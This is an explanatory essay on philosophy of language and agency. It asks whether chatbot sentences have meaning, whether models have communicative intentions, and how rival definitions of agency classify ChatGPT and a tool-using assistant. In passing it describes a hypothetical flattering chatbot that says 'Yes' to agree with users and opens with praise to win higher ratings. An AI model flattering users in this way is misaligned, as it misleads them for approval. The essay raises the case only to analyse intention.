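# Do language models mean what they say? Demanding and functional ideas of agency

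## Meaning, speaking and agency: the ideas the debate uses

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then produce new text. Some philosophers, linguists and computer scientists hold that a chatbot's sentences mean just what the same sentences would mean coming from a person, while others hold that they only look like language. They also disagree about whether the chatbot itself means anything by its sentences. Their answers depend partly on what they take an agent to be, that is, on what something needs in order to act rather than merely move or change.

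A very simple exchange is enough to raise all of this. A user asks Claude to name the Spanish capital, and the reply is "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, start from this example and keep apart several questions about it:

- Does the sentence have its ordinary English meaning, so that it is true just in case Madrid is the capital of Spain?
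- Does Claude mean, by producing it, that Madrid is the capital of Spain?
- Does Claude assert that Madrid is the capital of Spain?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not commit us to answering yes to the others. Even the question about the sentence has some practical importance. The columnist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 for a camp that would take his children on two odd days, got almost a dozen suggestions, all of them real, and enrolled his children in one. As Stone and Stojnić point out, anyone who calls the suggestions real is treating the names in the output as names of camps. Anyone who complains that a chatbot has made something up is also assuming that its output has meaning, because only a meaningful sentence can be false.

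### Sentence, speaker and speech act

Linguistic meaning is what words and sentences mean in a public language such as English. Speaker meaning is what a particular speaker means by an utterance on a particular occasion. The two usually coincide, so they are easy to confuse. Stone and Stojnić illustrate the difference with the story of Dr. X, who wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, which reads four, points at Room 9, where he thinks Mary is, and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse medicates Jane at seven and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. Dr. X meant Mary and six o'clock, but his words, as he used them there, referred to Jane and seven.

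A speech act is something a person does in speaking, such as asking, promising or asserting. Someone who asserts something presents it as true and becomes answerable for it, so other people may ask for their grounds or complain if it turns out to be false. An actor who shouts on stage that the theatre is on fire utters a meaningful sentence but asserts nothing. A liar does assert, and also means what he says in the technical sense, because he wants his hearer to believe it. Speaker meaning is therefore different from sincerity, although the everyday question "Do you mean that?" is often about sincerity. When a chatbot produces a sentence, somebody else may be the one asserting it, such as the company that put the chatbot on its website.

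### Grice's analysis of speaker meaning

Most later work on speaker meaning starts from the analysis in Grice's *Meaning* (1957). Grice first separated two uses of the verb "mean". Someone who says that those spots mean measles cannot add that the patient hasn't got measles. But someone who says that three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full can add that the conductor has made a mistake and there are seats left. Grice's analysis is about the second kind of meaning, which remarks also have.

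Grice first proposed that a speaker means something by an utterance if he intends it to produce a belief in an audience. This definition is too broad. A man might leave someone else's handkerchief near a murder scene so that the detective will suspect its owner, but nobody would say that he meant anything by the handkerchief. So the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise what he is trying to do. Even with this condition, the definition is too broad. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he wants this, but he is not telling her anything, because the head itself is enough evidence of the death.

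Grice identified the missing condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A husband who sees a photograph of his wife and another man in a compromising position will reach his own conclusions, whatever he thinks of the person who showed it to him. If he sees a drawing of the same scene instead, his conclusions depend on whether he thinks the person who drew it was informing him or just doodling.

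A speaker who means something therefore has three connected intentions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* has the example of Anne, who says, "I know where the keys are." On Grice's full analysis, Anne intends:

1. that her hearer come to believe that she knows where the keys are;
2. that her hearer recognise that she intends this;
3. that this recognition play a part in bringing the hearer to believe it.

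An intention with this structure is called a communicative intention, and it can lie behind requests as well as statements. Grice imagines wanting a very greedy man to leave the room. If he pointed at the door, he would be telling the man to leave, because he would be relying on the man to recognise what he wanted. He could also get the man to go by throwing a pound note out of the window, but that wouldn't be telling him to leave, because the man would go for the money and not because he recognised Grice's purpose.

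Grice denied that all this demands a great deal of silent planning, and said he had no intention of filling ordinary talk with complicated psychological events. Anne doesn't have to rehearse anything before she speaks, but she does need aims about what someone else will believe and why. That requirement poses a problem for chatbots.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large collection of simple computing units in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection. It works on tokens, which Anthropic describes as short chunks of text, such as common words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, set out the basic calculation. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for each token that might come next:

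P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

For example, "be" might get the highest probability after "To be or not to". The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Claude produces its sentence about Madrid this way, one token at a time.

The network first represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, which does not yet reflect the surrounding text. Layer by layer, the attention mechanism updates these numbers with information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the numbers for "it".

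The weights come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a collection of websites, books and code, often trillions of words long, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but, Anthropic notes, is not especially good at answering questions. Given the question about Spain, a base model might answer it or might continue with more quiz questions.

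Posttraining turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers train it further on examples of prompts with suitable responses, and then on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that Anthropic has used for Claude, people rank two or more texts, and training pushes the model towards outputs like the higher-ranked ones. Usually a second program, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings and then scores the model's outputs during training. Anthropic now also trains Claude with a constitution, a document about the values and behaviour that the company wants from it. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses this document to produce synthetic training data and rank responses, among other things.

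The program then picks one of the probable tokens, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls this choice. According to the glossary at Third Bit, the output is deterministic at temperature 0, while a temperature of 1 makes the program draw tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At temperature 1, the same question can produce "Madrid is the capital of Spain" one time and "The capital of Spain is Madrid" the next.

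This description doesn't mention an intention to inform anybody, but that doesn't show that there isn't one. Millière and Buckner warn against a similar inference, which they call the redescription fallacy: developers pretrain these models to predict tokens, so predicting tokens is all the models do, so they cannot reason or do anything else sophisticated. This argument leaves out posttraining. It also treats the goal that shaped a system as a complete account of what the system does, although a network trained only to predict text may be able to translate. Still, good performance is only provisional evidence of an underlying ability, since a model can succeed by exploiting superficial patterns in its training text.

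### Three conceptions of an agent

Whether a language model could have intentions depends on what one thinks intentions and agents are. The demanding conception requires an agent to have genuine mental states, such as beliefs and intentions, and some versions also require understanding, consciousness or interests of its own. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) discusses one such conception, the "standard theory" of agency, and counts its dependence on mental states as a significant shortcoming, because AI systems and other non-human things can behave very much like agents.

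On the less demanding, functional conception, a system is an agent if its behaviour or internal states play the roles that beliefs, desires and intentions play in people. Suppose an internal state of Claude's carries the information that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and this information affects what Claude writes about train routes, embassies and Spanish history. A functionalist then has some reason to count that state as a belief, whatever else Claude may lack.

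On the non-cognitive conception, acting, interacting and adapting are sufficient for agency, and mental states are not required, even in the functional sense. Floridi and Sanders proposed an account along these lines in 2004, built on interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, has since extended the idea to current AI. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the notice for one of his lectures, presents AI as a new kind of agency that gets things done without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), he compared chatbots to dishwashers. A visitor who finds clean dishes cannot tell whether Floridi or the machine washed them, and cannot infer from the dishes how they were washed. On this view, Claude can be an agent and act in producing its sentence, yet mean nothing by it. *Conversing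 with a Conversational Agent* (2026) takes a comparable position on conversation. It argues that people who talk with a chatbot are really conversing, not taking part in a simulation, and that we can accept this without crediting the chatbot with consciousness or a subjective point of view.

The three-way division of this debate comes from Huespe's (2025) master's thesis, *Meaning and Agency in Large Language Models*. Huespe adopts Floridi's distinction between cognitive and non-cognitive views of AI agency, and argues that existing accounts of meaning in language models all presuppose either a cognitive or a "soft-cognitive" notion of agency. "Demanding" and "functional" roughly correspond to "cognitive" and "soft-cognitive". Huespe proposes a non-cognitive account and asks how language models take part in the life of a linguistic community, leaving aside whether they reproduce the process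 by which humans produce meaning.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Stone and Stojnić condense the dispute about the sentence into three claims:

1. Chatbot talk is meaningful.
2. Chatbot talk is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots do not have communicative intentions.

These three claims cannot all be true, so everyone has to reject at least one. Ordinary practice supports the claim that chatbot talk is meaningful, since users act on chatbots' answers and critics call some of them false.

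The tie between meaning and intentions is more surprising, since one might expect the English language to fix the meaning of an English sentence, whoever or whatever produced it. Grice suggested, as a first attempt, that what an expression means in general is a matter of what people intend to bring about with it. Later philosophers gave intentions a larger role. "Racket" may be the word for a noise or a different word for a piece of sports equipment, and according to David Kaplan, the speaker's intention determines which word was used. Saul Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. If Kaplan and Kripke are both right, a system without intentions does not even produce the name "Madrid" when it outputs those letters.

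Stone and Stojnić argue that the designers' intentions cannot stand in for the chatbot's. An automatic sign at a railway station does get its meaning from its designers, because engineers decided in advance which words would report which state of the trains. Philosophers call this derived meaning. Nobody did this for chatbot output, they argue. Engineers designed the system, but none of them chose the words about Madrid to express a particular piece of information. The words came from a numerical calculation that engineers themselves find hard to analyse.

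Stone and Stojnić base their claim that chatbots have no communicative intentions mainly on how developers train them. Someone who wants to communicate wants to get a certain proposition across, whereas a reward model scores pieces of text and may favour certain words whatever they convey. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that he thinks it's P. A flattering system might begin with "Yes" in either case, and output "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right. An intention also commits a person to a course of action and rules out alternatives, and it is not clear that picking high-scoring text involves any such commitment. Finally, the scores reflect the combined preferences of many raters other than the current user, so it is hard to see in them an aim that this user should come to believe something, let alone that he should do so by recognising that aim.

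This case is serious but indirect, because it relies largely on the training objective. Millière and Buckner's point applies here too: a training objective does not fully describe what the trained system does. They think questions about what these models can do often need experiments on the trained models themselves. Stone and Stojnić claim to have strong reasons for their conclusion, but not proof.

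Sceptics deny that chatbot talk is meaningful. Emily Bender and her colleagues, in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", held that the meaning readers find in such text is an illusion that comes from their own grasp of language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, argue that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that meaning requires, though the two accept that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs.

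Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, by contrast, appear to reject the claim that chatbots lack communicative intentions. They regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans, that has beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that this doesn't explain what a communicative intention in ChatGPT would be. They instead deny that a speaker or chatbot must have such intentions for its words to have meaning. On their view, words get their meaning from conventions and from the history that connects them to earlier uses, whether a person or a chatbot produces them.

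Which conception of agency someone holds matters most when they assess the claim that chatbots have no communicative intentions. Someone with a demanding conception will accept the claim unless there is good evidence that the chatbot has a real mind. Someone with a functional conception will treat it as an empirical question and look for evidence in the chatbot's behaviour and inside the network. The non-cognitive conception allows that Claude acts but gives no grounds for attributing intentions to it. Anyone who holds this conception and also thinks that Claude's sentence is meaningful therefore has to deny that meaning depends on the producer's intentions, as Stone and Stojnić do.

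People who hold the other conceptions can also reject that connection, because doing so requires a view about language but not about agents. But rejecting it helps only with the meaning of the sentence. If Grice is right about speaker meaning, Claude means that Madrid is the capital of Spain only if it has communicative intentions, and whether it asserts this also depends on whether a chatbot can be answerable for anything.

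## Whether ChatGPT is an agent under different definitions

If ChatGPT is not an agent of any kind, it has no intentions, and on Grice's account it means nothing by its words. But the word "agent" is hard to define. People say that volcanoes destroy villages and that detergent cleans stains without thinking that either is an agent. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, uses such examples to explain the sceptic's view that talk of AI doing things is only a manner of speaking. AI researchers tend to assume, without arguing for it, that AI systems are agents. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts from an environment and perform actions.

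Whether ChatGPT is an agent also depends on which form of ChatGPT one means. As a plain chatbot, it responds to a user's prompt with text and then does nothing until the next prompt.

### Beliefs and desires as causes

In philosophy's best-known account of action, Donald Davidson's, someone acts when a belief and a desire give her a reason to do something and also cause her to do it. For example, a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If the wind blows an umbrella into her hand, she hasn't done anything. Elizabeth Anscombe did not think of reasons as causes. On her test, as Wong describes it, an action is intentional if the agent can say from her own point of view why she did it, even if she never thought about the reason at the time.

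Suppose ChatGPT advises a user to take an umbrella to Bilbao and, when asked why, mentions the forecast. This is weak evidence that the forecast was the reason for the advice, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any sentence, including one that somebody else wrote and pasted into the conversation. Davidson's condition requires more than the ability to give a reason. ChatGPT meets it only if something in the network is a belief about the weather, something else is a desire, and the two together caused the advice.

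Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, concede that ChatGPT does well if minds are systems that process representations of the world. It has information about rain and umbrellas and can draw the right inference. It cannot look out of the window, but neither can someone who relies on a newspaper forecast. It is harder to say what ChatGPT wants. It may want the user to stay dry, or training may only have given it a tendency to produce text that people rate highly. Whether it meets Davidson's definition therefore depends on what counts as a belief or a desire. If any state with the right role will do, ChatGPT may qualify. If beliefs and desires also require understanding or consciousness, it does not qualify unless someone can show that it has those too.

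### Criteria drawn from living things

Barandiaran and Almendros themselves reject the representational theory. They belong to the enactive tradition, which explains minds through the activity of living bodies. They start from a rough idea common to many definitions, that an agent does something by itself according to some goals or norms, and they turn it into three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

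- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- Normativity: what is good or bad for the system follows from what it needs in order to keep going.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system itself is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and adjusts them according to its own norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the molecules and membrane it is made of. Because it has to keep doing this, sugar is good for it and a chemical that damages the membrane is bad. It also swims towards the sugar under its own power. This last condition excludes cases such as a nurse turning a hospital patient over in bed, where the movement is good for the patient but is the nurse's action.

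None of this requires beliefs, so the account is demanding in a different way from Davidson's. It doesn't strictly require a metabolism either, because norms can also come from the network of habits a person sustains. For example, someone who has become a philosopher through years of reading and writing cares whether a paragraph is right.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails on individuality because people build and maintain it, and nothing it does keeps it in existence. It is also unclear what the individual would be. The network is a fixed set of operations, the conversation is text that passes through them, and the hardware works the same way whatever it is running. ChatGPT fails on normativity because its standard of success comes from outside, from the errors and rewards that developers use in training, and because getting things wrong puts it at no risk. As evidence,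 Barandiaran and Almendros point out that ChatGPT can often find its mistakes when a user asks, but never notices them unprompted. This evidence is out of date, since models that write out their reasoning before answering often correct themselves along the way. Self-correction doesn't satisfy the condition, though, because a system can find mistakes by someone else's standard, as a spell-checker does.

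ChatGPT partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry. A prompt starts it, but each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so it helps create the situation it responds to.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT is an "interlocutor automaton", a kind of library that talks. Its output has the structure of purposeful speech because people wrote the training text for their own purposes. They still consider the user's experience of conversation genuine, and think it arises partly because the user treats the system as if somebody were there.

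Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, apply enactive ideas to language. They regard language as something people do together, and deny that any collection of text could capture all of it. A candidate at a job interview, for example, uses words, tone and gestures to manage a delicate situation, and each answer creates a new problem for her to deal with. On their view, linguistic agency requires a body, participation in a shared activity and precariousness, meaning roughly that the speaker has something at stake. They argue that language models lack all three, and that current designs are probably incompatible with them. They consider playing with a baby who cannot yet talk closer to minimal language than producing grammatical sentences without a body.

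The claim about participation is the most doubtful, because users and ChatGPT do respond to each other over many turns. Birhane and McGann's argument also supports only the narrower claim that ChatGPT is not a linguistic agent in the way that humans are. It could still be one in another way, just as an Airbus flies even though, as they remark, we learn nothing important from it about how hummingbirds fly.

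### Things that are up to the agent

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier defines an agent as an entity that things can be "up to". The idea comes from the philosopher Helen Steward, who attributes agency to many animals because they settle at least how they do things. An animal has to eat, but it settles when to eat and which way to go. Its behaviour is predictable only up to a point, just as we may know roughly how a friend will take bad news and still be surprised. Van Lier calls this partial predictability "indeterminate determinability", a phrase borrowed from Edmund Husserl.

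Sampling gives ChatGPT's output a similar mixture. Van Lier leaves open whether ChatGPT is an agent, and asks, among other things, whether a language model can choose not to respond. Sampling is too weak a reason to call ChatGPT an agent, because a random number is no more up to ChatGPT than how a loaded die lands is up to the die.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, developed the idea into a test. An agent's actions depend on its accessible history, its environment and its adaptive repertoire (the range of things it can do, which grows as it learns), and they change all three in turn. An agent also forms new goals. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may start trying to open every other object it finds. The test doesn't require life or consciousness, so a machine could pass it. Single-celled organisms,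 including bacteria, which Barandiaran and Almendros count as agents, fail because their reactions depend on their species and not on anything the individual has learned.

ChatGPT also fails to qualify as an agent, at least for now, because people still prescribe what it learns and how. The same model came closer in 2023, when Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a system around it to run the characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character had a short biography, memories and plans, and its experiences affected what it did next. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one can argue that these characters are genuine agents within the simulation. Park and colleagues made no such claim, however, and the characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memories.

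### Agency through learning, and agency in degrees

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, bases agency on how a system learns. In supervised learning, a program receives the right answer to each example and adjusts itself to come closer to it. In reinforcement learning, it receives only rewards and must learn which outputs lead to them. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to inputs, which is enough to meet the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency. Butlin argues, however, that only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because only this training is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning what they help bring about later.

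Reinforcement learning typically aims to increase a sum of rewards over time:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a game move whose only reward is 10 points two moves later is worth 8.1, so it is better than a move whose only reward is 5 points right away.

The base model behind ChatGPT is not an agent by this standard, because pretraining does not reward a prediction for what it leads to. Posttraining differs because it includes reinforcement learning. A reward model scores a whole answer, so training can favour an opening sentence because of how the answer turns out. But one could also treat the whole answer as a single output with a single reward, in which case no part of it is a means to a later reward. The case for agency is clearer if training rewards the result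 of many separate steps, such as searching for a file, editing it and testing it.

Millière and Buckner conclude that many systems built on language models arguably meet the standard for agency in a later version of Butlin's account. To have desires on that account, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of goals through learning, whereas most of these systems have goals that designers chose.

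A system that clearly passes Butlin's test may still not mean anything by its words. Suppose a chatbot has learned in training to open with praise because flattered users give higher ratings. It selects words for their effects, but, as with Grice's pound note, producing an effect on someone isn't the same as telling them something.

Instead of a single test, Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions on which a system can have more or less agency. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) likewise recommends thinking in several dimensions over looking for one canonical definition. The plain chatbot has an uneven profile on Dung's five:

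- Goal-directedness: at the minimal level, a system aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them despite disturbances. "Aims" here means only that crediting the system with a goal helps us to predict, understand or control it. Dung thinks that complex language models have the goal of predicting text accurately in this sense.
- Autonomy: the system can start doing things by itself. ChatGPT can't, since it waits for a prompt.
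- Efficacy: the system can affect the world without somebody else's help. ChatGPT without added tools only supplies text, on which a person may or may not act.
- Planning: the system has learned to do things for the sake of later results. Dung draws on Butlin here, so ChatGPT's score depends on what reinforcement learning has taught it.
- Intentionality: the system acts for reasons. Dung considers it sufficient that a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them, and leaves open whether there are other ways. Whether ChatGPT does this is also open.

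The higher level of goal-directedness requires a particular kind of control. The system must represent how valuable each outcome is, and separately how likely each action is to lead to it, and then choose the action with the highest expected value:

EV(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × V(outcome)

To test whether an animal works out expected values or acts from habit, psychologists can teach a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food less appealing. A rat that works out expected values presses less straight away, while one that acts from habit carries on until it learns that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

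Dung would say that one system has more agency than another overall only if it is at least equal on every dimension and ahead on at least one. ChatGPT and a bacterium can't be ranked this way, because the bacterium moves and feeds without anyone's help, but ChatGPT is ahead on planning if its training has given it any ability to plan.

### Agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, counts ChatGPT as an agent but denies that it understands anything. Floridi and Sanders (2004) had set out three conditions for agency. An agent and its environment must be able to act on each other (interactivity), the agent must be able to change its state without a direct stimulus (autonomy), and its interactions must be able to change the rules by which it changes state (adaptability).

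ChatGPT is clearly interactive. It has some autonomy, because it can produce hundreds of tokens from one prompt with no further input, though it does nothing between prompts. Its adaptability is less clear. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, but a user can teach it a rule within a conversation. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil imagine a model that has not learned multiplication, and a prompt telling it to add A to itself B times when asked for the product of A and B. The model can then apply this rule to new numbers. Floridi and Sanders judge agency relative to a level of abstraction, meaning the set of features that an observer takes into account, so on their view ChatGPT adapts if we consider only the conversation, but not if we consider the weights.

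Van Lier objects that Floridi has not separated agency from intelligence. Somebody has to choose a good prompt and check and correct the text, so the agent that produces meaningful text is the user and ChatGPT together, and the user is intelligent. Barandiaran and Almendros reverse Floridi's phrase and see ChatGPT as collective human intelligence without agency.

### A system that works through a user's accounts

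Suppose a user connects an AI assistant of the kind available in 2026 to her email, calendar and bank card and asks it to organise a conference for sixty people. Over the next two weeks it compares venues, pays a deposit, writes to caterers and, when a speaker cancels, finds another one. The assistant still runs on a language model, but it can do this work because of the additions that Barandiaran and Almendros describe: longer memory, planning, checks on the system's own output, tools, and cooperation with other AI agents.

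They worried that errors would build up in long tasks if no human was there to catch them. If each step independently has a 98% chance of success, a fifty-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time. They thought it was too early to say whether such systems could even operate as if they were agents. The systems of 2026 can do so for many tasks, but reliability isn't one of the paper's three conditions for agency.

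The assistant scores much higher than the chatbot on Dung's dimensions. The speaker's email can set it to work without a new prompt, although the user arranged for this. Its efficacy rises from none to low, the level at which a system controls an environment but a person supervises and corrects it. It also plans, for instance by booking the hall before sending invitations. On Butlin's account, it is clearly an agent if developers trained it by rewarding the results of long tasks.

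Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's test is harder to apply. The assistant may have a history in its notes from earlier jobs, and its emails change its environment. But finding another speaker is only a step towards the user's goal, while the capuchin monkey began to try things nobody had set it to do. The assistant would come closer to passing the test if, after trouble with one caterer, it adopted the aim of checking suppliers' records and pursued it in later jobs without being told to.

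On Davidson's definition, the assistant gives us more behaviour to explain. Its next email would make sense if it believed the speaker had cancelled and wanted to fill the gap. This explanation may persuade people who accept functional beliefs and desires, but it won't persuade those who think beliefs require consciousness, because organising a conference well is not evidence of consciousness.

The assistant comes closer to meeting Barandiaran and Almendros's condition of interactional asymmetry, because it initiates more of what happens. It gets no closer to meeting their conditions of individuality and normativity. If the conference is a disaster, the user loses money and perhaps her reputation, but the assistant loses nothing it needs to keep going. The same would be true of a far more capable assistant. A system whose own activity kept it in existence might meet the conditions, and Barandiaran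 and Almendros leave open the possibility of genuine digital agency. The assistant has the same difficulty with Birhane and McGann's condition of precariousness, and even a robot body with sensors and limbs would not necessarily give it anything to lose.

| Definition | ChatGPT as a plain chatbot | The 2026 assistant | Could greater capability alone change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Open: depends on what counts as a belief or desire | Open, with more behaviour to explain | Not if beliefs require consciousness |
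| Barandiaran and Almendros | No: partly meets one condition of three | No: closer on asymmetry only | No |
| Birhane and McGann, on human linguistic agency | No | No | No |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Not yet | Possibly, if it forms goals of its own | Yes, if it includes forming new goals |
| Butlin | Arguably, because of reinforcement learning | Yes, if training rewarded long tasks | No: the kind of training decides |
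| Dung | Minimal goal-directedness, no autonomy or efficacy | Higher on autonomy, efficacy and planning | Yes, by degrees |
| Floridi | Yes | Yes, more clearly | It already counts as an agent |

### Do demanding definitions only describe humans?

Philosophers of action have mostly studied healthy adults. According to Wong, the prevailing view used to be that action requires reason and reason requires language, but critics now call this chauvinistic. A baby reaching for a toy cannot answer Anscombe's question, but seems to be doing something. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil similarly object that definitions requiring beliefs and desires exclude most animals.

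A follower of Davidson can reply that dogs and babies have simple beliefs and desires. This is plausible, but it loosens the notion of belief, and she then has to explain why the looser notion applies to a dog but not to ChatGPT. She might appeal to consciousness or to the dog's needs, but either would add to the original definition, which included only beliefs, desires and their effects.

Barandiaran and Almendros avoid the charge of chauvinism, since they count bacteria as agents, but their account may describe living things rather than agents. Dung argues that a definition shouldn't rule out artificial agents in advance, because no AI system would then count as an agent, even one that behaved and functioned exactly like a human. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that their conditions concern organisation, not biological material. But a machine might make plans and change its mind much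 as we do, while engineers supply its electricity and replace its parts. Unless its habits sustained themselves as a person's do, Barandiaran and Almendros would have to say that it never acts. That is hard to accept if acting means pursuing goals for reasons, but easier if an agent must have something at stake. Having something at stake may matter more for assertion, which makes speakers answerable for what they say, than for speaker meaning.

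### Do functional definitions admit thermostats?

A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C even when the weather changes or someone opens a window, so it seems to have the minimal goal-directedness that Dung describes. Dung excludes pocket calculators because they don't continuously seek out or maintain any state, but a thermostat does maintain one. Dung could reply that it doesn't do so in enough different kinds of situation, or that talk of goals adds nothing to a description of the sensor and the switch. Dung could also accept that the thermostat has only a very small degree of agency, since it would score almost nothing on the other dimensions. But then calling ChatGPT an agent is not very informative unless one also says on which dimensions and to what degree.

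Butlin's account excludes ordinary thermostats because they don't learn. But it appears to count very simple programs as agents, such as one that uses reinforcement learning to find a route through a maze. Such a program selects moves for their later results, but nobody would expect it to have intentions about anyone's beliefs.

Van Lier raises a similar objection to Floridi and Sanders, who describe an agent as a system that initiates a change in its environment and acknowledge that this doesn't distinguish a person from an earthquake. But they narrow this description with the three conditions. An ordinary thermostat fails them because its rule never changes. A thermostat that learns when a family gets up, and turns on the heating beforehand, arguably meets all three. *From AI to Octopi and Back* similarly objects that an octopus's tentacles satisfy the conditions but are not agents. Floridi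 can accept some of these cases because he doesn't infer understanding or intention from agency. For the same reason, his view that ChatGPT is an agent doesn't support the claim that it means what it says.

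## "A bat is stuck in the window": the argument that chatbot sentences have no meaning

Most people who read a chatbot's answer take it to be ordinary English, whatever they think about the chatbot as an agent. Much of the recent case against this goes back to a story about an octopus. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, used it to argue that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding, a branch of AI research.)

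### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

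A may notice nothing while they chat about their day, since the replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B used to praise messages like this, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!" and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus now fails because a useful answer requires connecting words with things. When they gave A's question to GPT-2, an early language model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

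Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, so E × I contains every pairing of an expression with an intent. M contains only the pairs in which people can use the expression to convey the intent. For example, it pairs "Open the window!" with wanting someone to open the window, but not with wanting to know the time. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. Bender and Koller also recognise conventional, or linguistic, meaning, which a listener combines with her knowledge of the situation to infer the speaker's intent. Only expressions travel along the cable, so the octopus never observes an intent or a conventional meaning. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how expressions are related to either.

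Bender and Koller make the same point about computer programs. They describe a language model that is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but is never shown what any program does. It would be unfair to ask this model what a program will output, and they say this is their point, because the training data lack the necessary information. They grant that some of the code consists of tests that state the right output for a given input. A learner that could recognise these tests would have partial grounding, meaning some connection between the symbols and what they are about.

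The story has turned out to be a poor prediction of what language models would be able to do, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and write working programs. This doesn't refute the principle behind it, because Bender and Koller applied that principle only to systems trained solely to predict text. They allowed that photographs, or records of whether a conversation succeeded, might supply what text lacks. Developers now train many chatbots on images as well as text, and on people's ratings of their answers.

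The argument is also about what the octopus learns, not directly about its sentences. Bender and Koller describe A as working out the conventional meaning that English gives to the octopus's words. So on their account, "Cool idea, great job!" has a conventional meaning, although the octopus has no access to it. Anyone who thinks the sentence itself means nothing needs a further argument.

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, reply that the octopus may have read too little. If it had tapped the transatlantic internet cable and followed the world's web traffic for twenty years, it might well have said something useful about sticks and bears, though it still couldn't have recognised a bear. They accuse Bender and Koller of treating understanding as one thing when there are several kinds. If someone carrying heavy boxes shouts "Door!", one hearer may be able to use the word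 in sentences, another to point at the door, and another to realise that she should open it. A language model can have the first ability without the other two.

Sahlgren and Carlsson also doubt that intents belong in a mathematical formula. It is unclear whether an intent goes with a word, a sentence or a whole novel, and speakers are not always the best judges of their own intents. A hearer who responds to "Door!" by taking the boxes has misread the request but correctly seen that the speaker needs help. And if understanding means recognising intents, a scripted program that books restaurant tables and sorts replies into a few categories would understand language better than a model that does nearly as well as people on reading tests. Bender and Koller can resist this comparison, because sorting replies into categories is not the same as working out what someone wants. Intents can also be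 vague and still have something to do with meaning. The two sides are closer on agency, since Sahlgren and Carlsson agree that a language model produces text only when prompted and that the intent usually comes from the person using it.

### Sita and the bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the sentences themselves have no meaning. Their premises are two of Stone and Stojnić's three claims: that chatbot talk is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions, and that chatbots have no such intentions.

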